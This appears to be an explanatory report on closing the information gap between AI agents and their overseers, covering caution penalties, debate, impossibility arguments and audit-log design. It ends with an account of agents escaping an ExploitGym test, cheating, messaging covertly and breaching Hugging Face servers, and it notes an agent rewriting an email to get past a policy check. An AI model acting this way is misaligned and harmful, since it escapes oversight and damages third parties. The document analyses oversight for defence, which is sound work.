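Suppose the purchasing agent scores an order from a new supplier at 10 and the fallback, asking a human buyer, at 4. One overseer's scores for the two options differ by 1 and another's by 2, so the penalty on the order is 3λ. When λ is 1, the order's score drops to 7, which is still above 4, so the agent places the order. When λ is 2.5, the score drops to 2.5 and the agent asks the buyer.

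After each action, the software records a loss between 0 and 1 and changes the caution level, λ, by η × (loss − α), where η sets the size of the adjustment and α is the failure rate the hospital will accept. If α is 5% and η is 0.5, a complete failure raises λ by 0.475 and a safe action lowers it by 0.025. Nineteen safe actions cancel one failure, so λ stays level only if one action in twenty fails. If failures are more frequent, λ rises until the agent uses the fallback often enough to bring them back down to that rate.

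Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over a long run will not exceed the target, even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces. They tested the method on a modified set of software-repair tasks, where weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent that was trying to do harm. In text-based games, the method substantially reduced ethical violations while preserving the agent's score. Violation rates in both tests were close to the targets.

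The guarantee requires a safe fallback, which a hospital may not have if someone needs the filters tonight. At least one overseer must also score a harmful action differently from the fallback, because an action they all score the same as the fallback gets no penalty at any caution level. The guarantee also limits only the average loss, and one disastrous order counts as a loss of at most 1, the same as any other complete failure.

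The software also has to observe the loss. If filters fail six months after delivery, it will by then have recorded a long series of actions as safe and lowered its caution. Recording filter failures as well as deliveries would correct this.

A weak overseer can also help by intervening at the right moments. In a simple simulation from their earlier work on the Oversight Game, Overman and Bayati gave the overseer no knowledge of the agent's task. It could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. The agent learned to ask for help near danger, the overseer learned to intervene there, and the pair completed the task without a safety violation. But the overseer could intervene only when the agent asked, so the result doesn't apply to an agent that prefers not to ask.

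### What the judge can look up

Debate reduces a large dispute to a small one, but the judge still needs some way to settle the small one. For example, two debaters can't usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads or tails if the judge never sees the coin. In the digit experiment, the players chose which pixels to reveal but could not fake them. Irving and colleagues treat this restriction as a requirement for any debate about material that the judge can't see in full.

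Trustworthy evidence can help even when the judge sees very little of it. Irving and colleagues also built a game in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is before a judge who can't see it. Each player may reveal one pixel to the judge. Players can also describe any pixel in words, but if a description is false, the opponent can reveal that pixel and win. This threat discourages players from lying even about pixels that are never revealed. In informal games, Irving and colleagues found that it was extremely difficult to lie successfully.

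A log can do the same job for an AI agent's work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe two debaters who disagree about a large software change and narrow their dispute to which version of a library is running. The judge can check the version without understanding the rest of the code. In the hospital debate, the manager needed only one of the 1,024 invoices, but the hospital had to keep them all because nobody knew in advance which one the debaters would dispute. It also had to store them where neither debater could change them.

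Debate thus makes a long record more useful to an overseer who has no time to read it, but it can't replace a record nobody kept. If two models disagree about the delivery time on the $9 supplier's page and the hospital never saved the page, the manager has to decide which model to believe.

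## Who says the gap cannot be closed?

A hospital that failed to save a supplier's page could have avoided the gap by keeping better records. Some writers make the much stronger claim that people could not understand an advanced AI system even with every record of it. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, states this claim in the most absolute terms.

### Explanations that have to be perfect

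In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it can be "both 100% accurate and comprehensible". He calls it incomprehensible if no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation. He argues that both limits will apply to some decisions of a superintelligent system, meaning one far more capable than people. He accepts that people can fully understand narrow systems, such as a program that plays tic-tac-toe.

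His main example is a lender whose neural network approves or refuses loans using 100 facts about each applicant. An explanation that lists every fact and every weight in the network is accurate but useless. One that mentions only the two most important facts is easy to follow, but the other 98 also contributed, and without them the decision might have been different.

Whether the short explanation misleads depends on those 98 facts. Suppose the lender adds up points and approves any total above zero. If two large debts contribute −60 and the 98 facts could add at most +40, the debts guarantee a refusal, and naming them accurately explains it. If the 98 facts could add +100, the debts alone would not guarantee a refusal. Such limits are much harder to work out for neural networks because of how they combine their inputs, but an explanation can leave out most of what went into a decision without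 being wrong.

Yampolskiy also makes a general argument that treats an explanation as a compressed copy of the decision and the model behind it. There are 2^N strings of N bits and only 2^N − 1 shorter ones, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. The counting is correct, but the hospital's manager only needs to know whether her purchasing agent saw the $9 offer, not how to rebuild the agent, and "yes" can be a completely accurate answer. Yampolskiy also objects that a system limited to decisions it can explain would sometimes have to pass over the best one. That is a drawback of requiring explanations, which is a weaker claim than saying they are impossible.

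Another of Yampolskiy's arguments maps decisions onto statements about whole numbers, and explanations onto proofs. Gödel showed that some true statements of arithmetic have no proof within a given formal system, so Yampolskiy concludes that some decisions have no explanation. He concedes that the mapping doesn't preserve what the decisions mean, which badly weakens the argument. When a program finishes, the list of its steps is a proof that it produced that output. The list may be too long for anyone to read, but that isn't a consequence of Gödel's theorem. And if nobody can prove that a decision was right, the agent has no proof either, so it has no information advantage over the overseer on that point.

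Yampolskiy's argument from human limits is more persuasive. People hold about seven items in short-term memory, while a machine can hold billions. Adults simplify when a small child asks where babies come from, and a superintelligent system might have to simplify even more for adults. It could also tailor believable lies to each listener, so Yampolskiy finds it surprising that anyone proposes exposing people to competing AI arguments, as Irving and colleagues do. But auditors can check a bank's accounts without holding them all in short-term memory, because they have paper, software and colleagues to help. Some ideas may stay out of reach even with such help, but Yampolskiy doesn't show that an overseer would need them.

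*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) is more cautious than Yampolskiy's work from two years earlier. It lists more than 40 results and notes whether each has a proof. Brcic and Yampolskiy mark unexplainability as unproven. Incomprehensibility has a proven version, but it equates comprehending something with producing a proof. They count the uncontrollability of AI as proven only "under degenerate conditions", and conclude overall that deductive results rule out 100% guarantees of security. They also discuss a theorem from control theory on which the simplest *optimal* controller must mirror the system it controls, but point out that a controller can be good enough without being optimal.

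Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that advanced AI "cannot be fully controlled". The claim depends heavily on the word "fully". *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the case he made in a podcast interview, where he compared permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Such control, he argued, would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a hundred years or more. A system that rewrites itself could also store parts of its code elsewhere, where no verification could reach them. Because the failure would be existential, there would be no second chance.

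This standard is reasonable for a system whose first failure could kill everyone, but far too strict for a purchasing agent that occasionally orders the wrong filters. A system with a 0.1% chance of failure each year has about a 90% chance of getting through a century without one. Those odds would be excellent for the purchasing agent but terrible for the first system.

### Data without the concepts to read them

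Markus Brunnermeier's *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), a paper for the Federal Reserve's August symposium at Jackson Hole, starts with ordinary information gaps, in which both sides describe the world in the same terms. Two bond traders may disagree about whether interest rates will rise next because they have seen different data, but each knows what the other means by a rise. Communication, monitoring and contracts can narrow this kind of gap.

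Asymmetric understanding is a deeper gap, because the agent may sort the world into categories that its overseer doesn't have. Brunnermeier writes that the overseer cannot interpret the agent's decision rule "even in principle", while the agent, trained on an enormous amount of human writing, can predict the overseer rather well.

He defines understanding relative to a question. Someone understands a thing if her model of it answers the question, and if adding correct, deeper detail would not change the answer by more than an agreed tolerance, even when circumstances change within a stated range. In symbols, her model M is good enough if ‖a(M, i) − a(M′, i)‖ ≤ ε for every correct refinement M′ and every change i in that range, where a is the answer and ε is the tolerance.

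Suppose the hospital manager's agent avoids unfamiliar suppliers, but she believes it buys the cheapest filter that fits. She wants to predict the price it will pay to within $1, even if new suppliers appear. When a new supplier offers filters at $9, she predicts $9 and the agent pays $12. She doesn't understand the agent well enough to predict the price that closely, though she may be able to predict whether it will order filters at all.

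Understanding in this sense doesn't require knowing the mechanism. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but researchers didn't explain how it works until 1971, and the explanation didn't change how doctors prescribed it. Brunnermeier thinks overseers can't understand AI agents this way because the agents can act strategically and fabricate evidence about themselves.

Brunnermeier's recurring example comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol. Professional commentators thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake, but the move later helped it win. AlphaGo had evaluated the position better than the experts. Brunnermeier says this asymmetry "dissolved" once the commentators understood the move's logic. He also cites evidence that human players became more inventive after AlphaGo's victory.

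So people closed this gap by learning new concepts. "Even in principle" is defensible if the overseer's concepts stay fixed, but overseers can learn. Elsewhere, Brunnermeier requires only that a decision rule be "non-explainable in practice", and he reports that current methods often fail to turn records of a network's activity into a faithful explanation. He also notes that researchers have found some recognisable features inside large models. This is evidence that the problem is unsolved today, but it doesn't follow that the gap can't be closed even in principle.

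### Can misalignment be undetectable?

Brunnermeier also writes that under asymmetric understanding, misalignment becomes "undetectable rather than merely contractible". But an agent's results can reveal its aims even when people can't read its decision rule. People with no idea how AlphaGo chose its moves could see who had won, and the hospital's technician can see that a filter doesn't fit. Brunnermeier cites two incidents from the summer of 2026 in which people discovered that AI agents had gone beyond what their security tests allowed. These incidents don't refute him, because nobody knows how many others went unnoticed, but they show that an unreadable decision rule doesn't always hide misconduct.

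Economists disagree about how many of the usual tools for handling information asymmetry work on AI agents. Bergemann and colleagues build their theory on an agent's type, its preferences and capabilities. Brunnermeier holds that an AI agent has no type to elicit and that its explanations of itself are cheap talk, meaning statements it can make freely and has no incentive to make honestly. The main question is whether a trained model's preferences are stable enough for the theory. The model's explanations matter less to the dispute than they seem to, because the theory can use test scores instead.

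Other AI systems could check the agent's work so that people wouldn't need to understand it. Brunnermeier argues that near-copies of a single model would share its blind spots, so a hundred of them would be little better than one. Checkers built on different models would give better evidence, but someone would still have to decide whether to trust them.

Mathematics partly avoids this problem because software can check a formal proof step by step. Brunnermeier points out that AI improves fastest in fields where results are easy to check, so human understanding also falls behind fastest there. This is a loss for mathematicians, but it matters less to overseers. They can know that a result is correct without understanding why, so the gap in oversight can stay closed even as the gap in understanding widens.

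Brunnermeier calls his policy discussion speculative and his scenario adverse, and thinks AI's advantages for finance probably outweigh the risks. He writes that neither explainability nor alignment is "an all-or-nothing property", and his proposals assume people can keep some control without full understanding. A regulator can license a drug once, because the drug is stable, doesn't strategise and acts by a limited route. An AI financial product has none of these properties, so he would make its approval revocable, monitor it after release and give the supervisor a more capable model than the one it supervises. He doubts human sign-off on large trades would add much, because a person who can't understand a trade approves it blindly.

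### Too slow, or never?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are among the most pessimistic writers on AI. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they warn that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Yet they don't say that reading a model's internals is impossible. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the book's website, they guess that interpretability, the study of those internals, is between 1/50th and 1/5,000th as far along as it needs to be. They compare it with how well IBM's engineers understood the numbers inside Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. They would still advocate spending a billion dollars on interpretability.

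If progress could be measured on such a scale and doubled every year, a field 1/50th of the way there would need a little under six more years, and a field 1/5,000th of the way there would need about twelve. Nobody knows whether progress will double every year. But a claim of this kind is about whether the work can be finished by a deadline, so faster research or slower AI development would change the answer.

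Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, sounds more hopeful. He accepts that people often struggle to understand the patterns AI finds in DNA and proteins, but says recent research shows interpretability can help. Kolt also stops well short of saying the gap cannot be closed, writing that human oversight and monitoring are "not, on their own, an adequate solution", partly because agents may work at superhuman speed and scale.

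Developers increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, including in safety evaluations. The people in charge may then struggle to verify that oversight, which is Brunnermeier's question about who checks the checkers. Researchers are working on ways to verify AI overseers and on evaluations that stay informative when a model can tell that it is being tested, but they have not solved either problem.

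### Managing the gap

Travis LaCroix of Durham University objects to the word "solving". *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* describes alignment as a class of problems that arise, to varying degrees, whenever people delegate tasks to AI systems. A system can suit its developer but fail the people it affects. LaCroix would therefore ask whether it is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs, and leave institutions to manage the remaining misalignment.

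On this view, some of the missing information lies outside the model. The hospital may not know how the vendor trained the purchasing agent, and a patient may not know that the agent exists. LaCroix blames much of this on secrecy, incentives and unequal resources. The vendor could close part of the gap by handing over documents, and audits, incident reports and independent evaluations could force disclosure of some of the rest.

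LaCroix expects alignment to become harder as systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect people with more varied interests. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is an easier case because its target is well defined and few groups have a direct stake in what it does.

LaCroix claims that for sufficiently complex objectives, "measuring degrees of misalignment is impossible in principle". The argument is that if designers could reliably measure the distance between a system's target and what people really want, they could use the measure to build a better target, which they can't do. But a measure can be reliable and still be useless as a training target. For example, a hospital technician can tell whether a filter fits, but it would be impractical for her to check every trial run in an agent's training. She can still check a sample of real orders and estimate how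 often the agent gets them wrong.

The claim is stronger for goals that people dispute, such as a fair division of the hospital's budget. But in those cases neither the manager nor the agent has an agreed standard, so better information about the agent wouldn't supply one.

Some serious people say the gap can't be closed, but none of these writers reports what alignment researchers in general believe. The long list compiled by Brcic and Yampolskiy would be the best evidence that the field regards the gap as unsolvable, but they surveyed theorems rather than opinions, and the theorems mostly rule out guarantees. Brunnermeier is an economist describing a scenario he wants central banks to prepare for. Christiano and colleagues called the problem of eliciting a model's knowledge unsolved, but were optimistic about it.

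## What do audit trails and transaction logs record, and what do they prove?

Several of the arguments so far depended on the overseer having a complete and accurate log. Most organisations have much less, such as the hospital payment system's transaction log. An audit trail covers more than a transaction log. It records an agent's inputs, actions, authority and results in time order so that other people can reconstruct what happened.

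Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) set out an early agenda for such records in *Visibility into AI Agents*. They assessed three ways of making agents' activity visible: identifiers that show which agent took part in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. They described versions of each that differ in how much they reveal and how intrusively they collect data. They distinguished visibility from explainability, meaning whether anyone can understand why a system produced an output.

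*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a trail that covers a model's whole life and links technical events, such as training runs and deployments, to the approvals and waivers behind them. Such a trail could show that the vendor replaced the purchasing agent's model the night before the filter order, and who authorised the change. It would not show the order itself because, as *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out, these events cover a model's development and deployment, not the tool calls, retries and delegations of an agent at work.

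### What an entry should contain

A useful entry about the filter order would have at least eight fields:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 March, 14:32:07 |
| Agent identity | Purchasing agent, copy 14 |
| Authority | The manager's instruction to restock, and her approval of this order |
| Input | Stock report; supplier pages with offers at $9 and $12 |
| Tool call | Place order |
| Parameters | Part number, supplier, 500 units, $12 each |
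| Result | Supplier's confirmation |
| Parent task | Restock pump supplies |

The identity field has to distinguish between copies of an agent. If the hospital runs twenty copies of one model under one login, nobody can tell which copy placed the order. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends an identifier for each running instance, including subagents.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built a more detailed recorder, described in *Agent Flight Recorder*. It stores the action the model proposed separately from the command the software ran, because the two can differ. It also stores which automatic checks evaluated the action, who approved it and what the approver saw on screen, where the agent's information came from, and which software versions were running. It leaves out the model's written reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that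 this text varies between model providers and raises privacy concerns, and that some providers may forbid customers to log it. Google, by contrast, recommends keeping intermediate reasoning steps where feasible.

Separate fields make a log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in simulated logs and searched for evidence of them. A text search for one safety check returned 79 events, only one of them relevant, while a search on a dedicated field returned that event alone. The researchers chose both the failures and the queries. They also compared their system with a very basic log, so a mature commercial system might have done better than 1 in 79.

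Designers must choose a log's fields before anything goes wrong. Suppose the hospital requires a manager's approval for any order above $5,000, and the filters cost $6,000. If the log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from it whether the order broke the rule, however many events it contains. Nian and colleagues prove more generally that nobody can determine from a record whether a rule was followed if the record omits a field the rule depends on. They concede that this isn't a deep result, but it means that omitting one field can make a whole class of rules impossible to check afterwards.

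### One order in three records

The answers to the four questions about the filter purchase depend on whether the hospital keeps only the payment log, also keeps a log of the agent's tool calls, or keeps a full transcript of the run.

| Question | Payment log | Tool-call log | Full transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Bought 500 filters at $12 | Every logged step, including searches and messages | The same steps |
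| What did it see? | No answer | The $9 offer, if the log keeps what each tool returned | All the text it received |
| Why did it act as it did? | No answer | Clues from the sequence of steps | The agent's written reasons, if kept, which may not be the real ones |
| Is the result any good? | Only the price | Any checks the agent ran | Any checks the agent ran |

Even the transcript doesn't show whether the filters fit, because nobody had tried one in a pump when the agent placed the order. The technician's test provides evidence that no record of the purchase could contain.

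The "if" in the tool-call column matters because a log can record an action without its details. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that shows an agent queried a database but omits the query and the data returned. A count of logged actions would make that log look thorough. In the hospital's case, the manager could no more learn about the $9 offer from an entry that reads "opened supplier page" than from the payment log.

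### A chain of three entries

Someone could also alter the record later, so engineers use hash chains to expose edits. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character changes the fingerprint, and for the functions in common use, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. Each entry in a hash chain includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. The fingerprints below are shorter stand-ins for real ones.

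| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Found filters at $9 and $12 | None | A7 |
| 2 | Declined the $9 offer | A7 | K2 |
| 3 | Ordered 500 filters at $12 | K2 | P9 |

Suppose an employee changes entry 2 to "No cheaper offer available". Its fingerprint becomes D4, but entry 3 still carries the old fingerprint, K2, so anyone who recomputes the chain will find the mismatch. The employee can remove the mismatch by writing D4 into entry 3. That changes entry 3's fingerprint from P9 to M6, and the chain is consistent again. The chain now ends in M6 instead of P9, so only someone who kept a copy of P9 will notice the edit.

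The person who keeps the copy has to be outside the employee's control. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a safeguard for AI agents that design genomes, concedes that in its current release a single administrator controls both the log and the software that verifies it. That administrator could rewrite the chain without detection. The copy also exposes deletions from the end of the log. Without it, an employee could remove entry 3, and entries 1 and 2 would look like a valid, shorter log. BioFirewall therefore lets a verifier hold both the last fingerprint and the number of entries.

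Publishing the latest fingerprint somewhere the log's operator can't change it is known as anchoring. The place could be an auditor's storage, a timestamping service or a public ledger such as a blockchain. The Agent Flight Recorder combines the fingerprints of every 100 entries into one and publishes only that, so no content becomes public. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested each kind of tampering at ten positions in a simulated log of 10,000 entries:

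| Tampering | Hash chain alone | With batches of 100 | With public anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 90% detected | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Show different histories to different readers | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain alone missed changes to the last entry because no later entry contained its fingerprint. Unlike the employee in the example, the simulated attacker evidently didn't recompute every later fingerprint. If it had, the chain alone would have exposed none of the changes.

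Anchoring 100,000 entries in batches of 100 would cost about $2.30 on a low-fee network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself, at the fees the researchers assumed. The hospital would produce that many entries in a little over eight days if each of its 300 daily orders took forty steps. Smaller batches cost more but leave less time for an intruder to alter entries before the next anchor. At one entry per second, a batch of 100 leaves a gap of up to 100 seconds.

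Many organisations don't need a public ledger. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a hash chain in storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for internal audits, and that two companies with an agreed auditor may find a timestamping service simpler. Public anchoring is most useful when the parties to a dispute never agreed on anyone to trust. A log that stays entirely with the operator doesn't work in such a dispute. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that such a log may reveal tampering, but its readers still have to trust the operator.

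### Intact, complete, true and permitted

An unaltered log can still mislead. When an auditor reports that a log "verifies", she has usually checked its integrity, but a manager may think she means any of four properties.

| Property | Meaning | How the filter log could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Nobody changed an entry after the system wrote it | Someone changes the price from $12 to $9 |
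| Completeness | Every relevant action has an entry | The agent emails the supplier through a tool that keeps no log |
| Truth | The entry was accurate when the system wrote it | The agent records "specification checked" without checking it |
| Permission | The agent had authority for the action | The agent orders with a valid password but without the approval it needed |

Hash chains and anchoring establish only a log's integrity. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives a short proof that they can't reveal an action that was never recorded. Suppose the operator of the purchasing agent claims that the agent never sent patient data to a supplier. The log would be identical, including its fingerprints and signatures, whether the claim was true or the agent had sent data once and the operator's software hadn't recorded it. No check of the log can therefore distinguish the two cases.

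The same work cites an experiment on the software that runs an agent. Researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that this software kept about itself. A hash chain over the log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the software detected all 28. The sample is small, but the result is in the direction the proof predicts.

Showing that an agent broke a rule therefore takes less evidence than showing that it didn't. One authenticated action, together with a complete list of the agent's permissions, can be enough to prove a violation. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* says that to support a claim of good behaviour, an auditor needs independent records in which any violation would have appeared. The hospital's bank keeps such records for payments, since it logs every payment from the hospital's account regardless of what the agent's software recorded. The hospital's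 mail server could serve the same purpose for emails, provided the agent had no other way to send them.

The Agent Flight Recorder explicitly does not aim for a complete record. It sits at a gateway between the agent and its tools, so it misses any action that bypasses the gateway. The published chain would reveal a missing batch but not an event that someone kept out of a batch before it closed. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway on special hardware that can prove to outsiders what code is running. This would make it much harder for an operator to disable the recorder secretly. They haven't built this yet, and they expect some risk to remain even if they do.

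A log's accuracy depends on what the system originally recorded. Once an intruder controls the computer that runs the agent, new entries may be false, and a hash chain will preserve them just as it preserves true ones. Good design can prevent some ordinary errors. For example, a log that stores the supplier's reply is better evidence than one that stores the agent's summary of it, although the supplier may also have been wrong.

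### A valid password is not permission

In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) separate authentication, which establishes who made a request, from authorisation, which determines whether the rules allow it. An agent with a valid credential may still lack authority for a particular order. They argue that software should check authorisation at every tool call rather than once when the agent starts work.

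Audit trails and transaction logs trace authority from the human user, through the organisation that deploys the agent, to the main agent, its subagents and finally the tool. An attacker can misuse that authority without stealing a password. If a supplier hides an instruction on its web page and the agent follows it, the agent uses the user's authority to do what the supplier wants. The log will contain a genuine credential, an accurate price and a real order. To discover the problem, an auditor would also need a record of where the agent's information came from.

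Some payment systems record the buyer's authorisation along with the transaction. In the version of the Agent Payments Protocol that Google announced in 2025, buyers sign digital "mandates". A buyer who is present signs the exact basket and price. If the agent will buy later in her absence, she signs conditions in advance, such as a price limit. With a signed mandate for filters at up to $12, the supplier could prove to a bank or a court that the manager had authorised the purchase, which addresses the problem economists call nonverifiability. The mandate would not show that a $9 offer existed, or why the agent declined it.

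### What *Auditable Agents* measured

Nian and colleagues propose five conditions that an agent's records must meet before an audit can reach a defensible verdict:

- *Action recoverability*: the record contains the relevant actions in enough detail to reconstruct them.
- *Lifecycle coverage*: it includes blocked attempts, retries, approvals and handovers as well as successful actions.
- *Policy checkability*: it has the fields an auditor needs to decide whether an action complied with a rule.
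- *Responsibility attribution*: it connects each action to whoever asked for it, through every agent in between.
- *Evidence integrity*: it has protection against later changes.

Their example of lifecycle coverage is an agent that tries to email customer information. A policy check blocks the email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. A log of successful actions would show only a database query and an approved email, so an auditor couldn't tell whether the agent had complied from the start or had found a way around the check.

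The integrity scale has four levels: no protection, a log that allows only additions, a hash chain, and a digital signature. Even a digitally signed log can still be incomplete. Nian and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure of lifecycle coverage can't by itself distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. They suggest the software might have to mark the start and end of every phase.

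They present three kinds of evidence that agents need better records and could have them. The first is a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects, which produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted unchecked input from the language model. Such a tool may well produce untrustworthy records, but the scan looked only for security weaknesses. It did not identify missing log fields or measure how much of each agent's behaviour an auditor could reconstruct.

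A program called Aegis intercepts each tool call, checks it against the operator's rules, and allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. It then writes a signed entry into a hash chain. This added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a language model typically takes to respond. At the hospital's 12,000 steps a day, the delay comes to about 100 seconds a day. In the test, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly stopped six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). Its records identify the agent that made a call but not everyone who delegated the work to it.

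A third set of experiments tested what an auditor could recover without the logs. The researchers had each agent in a group of four to six hide a faint statistical pattern in its choice of words. An auditor with the right key could then assign 82–87% of the words in the group's final text to the correct agent. When the researchers removed every agent identifier, accuracy fell to 22–24%. Other methods scored at most about 4%. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17–25% of the time, so this result is weak unless the measure is stricter than simple matching. The other methods' low scores suggest it may be. Either way, the technique recovers who wrote which passage, but it can't recover a tool call that left no text or repair an altered record.

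Nian and colleagues developed the tools behind all three sets of results, and they say independent replication would strengthen their case. They have not yet shown a complete audit of a deployed system. The results make it hard to argue that good logging is too slow or too expensive, but they don't establish that an auditor with such a log would reach the right verdict. The framework also covers only rules that a machine can check, such as a requirement that someone approve an order, so it can't cover a rule that the agent must buy sensibly.

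### Who has the log?

The hospital may not hold the records it needs. An organisation that rents a model over the internet can usually log what it sends, what it receives and which tools the agent calls. However, Lim (2026), in *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax*, notes that it rarely has access to the model's internal traces and may lack full interaction logs. The supplier and the bank each have other records. When people copy an agent's output into an email or a report, they often lose the information about which agent produced it. Combining several organisations' partial records into one verdict, without any of them seeing everything, is still an open research problem.

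A contract can solve some of this. The hospital could require the vendor to keep full logs, hand them over on request and announce every model change. The hospital could also run the gateway itself to get a record the vendor can't edit.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, warn that AI models may help write the monitoring and logging code that developers later rely on to oversee AI. In that case, an independent record would have to be independent of the model as well as the company.

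### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets the most explicit logging duties. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that supply these systems, to keep the logs they control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.

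These duties don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Buying pump filters probably isn't a high-risk use, so the hospital's records of this order would depend on its own policy and its contract with the vendor.

Even where the Act applies, it requires little. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that Article 12 does not prescribe cryptographic protection against tampering. A provider could therefore comply with the article and still be able to rewrite its log. The duties to keep logs cover only the logs under each party's control, so a deployer has no duty under Article 26 to keep a trace that only its vendor holds.

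The six-month minimum may also be too short. If the filters start to fail in the seventh month, the hospital may already have deleted the evidence of what the agent read. But transcripts can contain patients' personal data, and privacy law limits how long organisations may hold it.

Part of this conflict has a technical solution. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system for authorising agents' actions that encrypts the sensitive content of each log entry and calculates the chain from fingerprints of that content. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted content and records the erasure in the log. An auditor can still verify that the agent made a request and what the system decided, but nobody can recover the details. If the erased content was the page with the $9 offer, the manager can no longer use the log to see that offer. Whether such methods satisfy European privacy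 law depends on the jurisdiction and on whether the remaining information can still identify someone.

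## What have logs revealed about agents' behaviour in practice?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outside investigators each published an account based on different records. Comparing the accounts shows what each group could learn from its records and how long that took.

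The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it meant to isolate each agent from the internet and from the other agents. Many tasks were impossible to complete in the required way. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for one another in a shared system that supplied software packages.

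The outside investigators were two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. The agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

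According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents found login credentials that other people had exposed online, ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with its safeguards reduced for the test.

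### Two companies, each with part of the evidence

Hugging Face, which uses a language model to sort its security alerts, noticed the intrusion first from a combination of signals. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company then used AI systems to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions in hours instead of the usual days. Commercial models refused to process the log because it was full of real attack commands, so Hugging Face ran an openly downloadable model on its own computers. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days.

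Hugging Face learned from this log in detail what the attacker had done and which credentials it had taken. It could also tell that the attacker was an autonomous system of agents, but not whose agents they were. It incorrectly suggested that the agents used either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted model that anyone could download.

OpenAI had the missing evidence but didn't know it. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. That activity was not part of the attack on Hugging Face, but while investigating it, OpenAI's staff found an account with an outside service where the agents had been storing files.

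On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among those files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in, and said its own investigation had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. Once the two companies compared records, they could connect the attack to the agents within a day.

### Warnings that people saw

OpenAI's records also show that it had earlier chances to discover the problem. An agent in a training run left the first message for other agents on 12 May, asking for a file it couldn't find. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents accessing the internet against the rules.

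On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the package system as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

Heavy traffic from the agents then crashed the package system on 4 July. Responders took it offline and rebuilt it after finding that someone had gained administrator control of it. But the incident response managers did not understand that the agents were communicating, or why that mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July, and within about a day agents had reached the internet again.

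Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to notice warnings and to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. In June, at least, people had the relevant records and read them correctly as far as they went, but underestimated what they had found.

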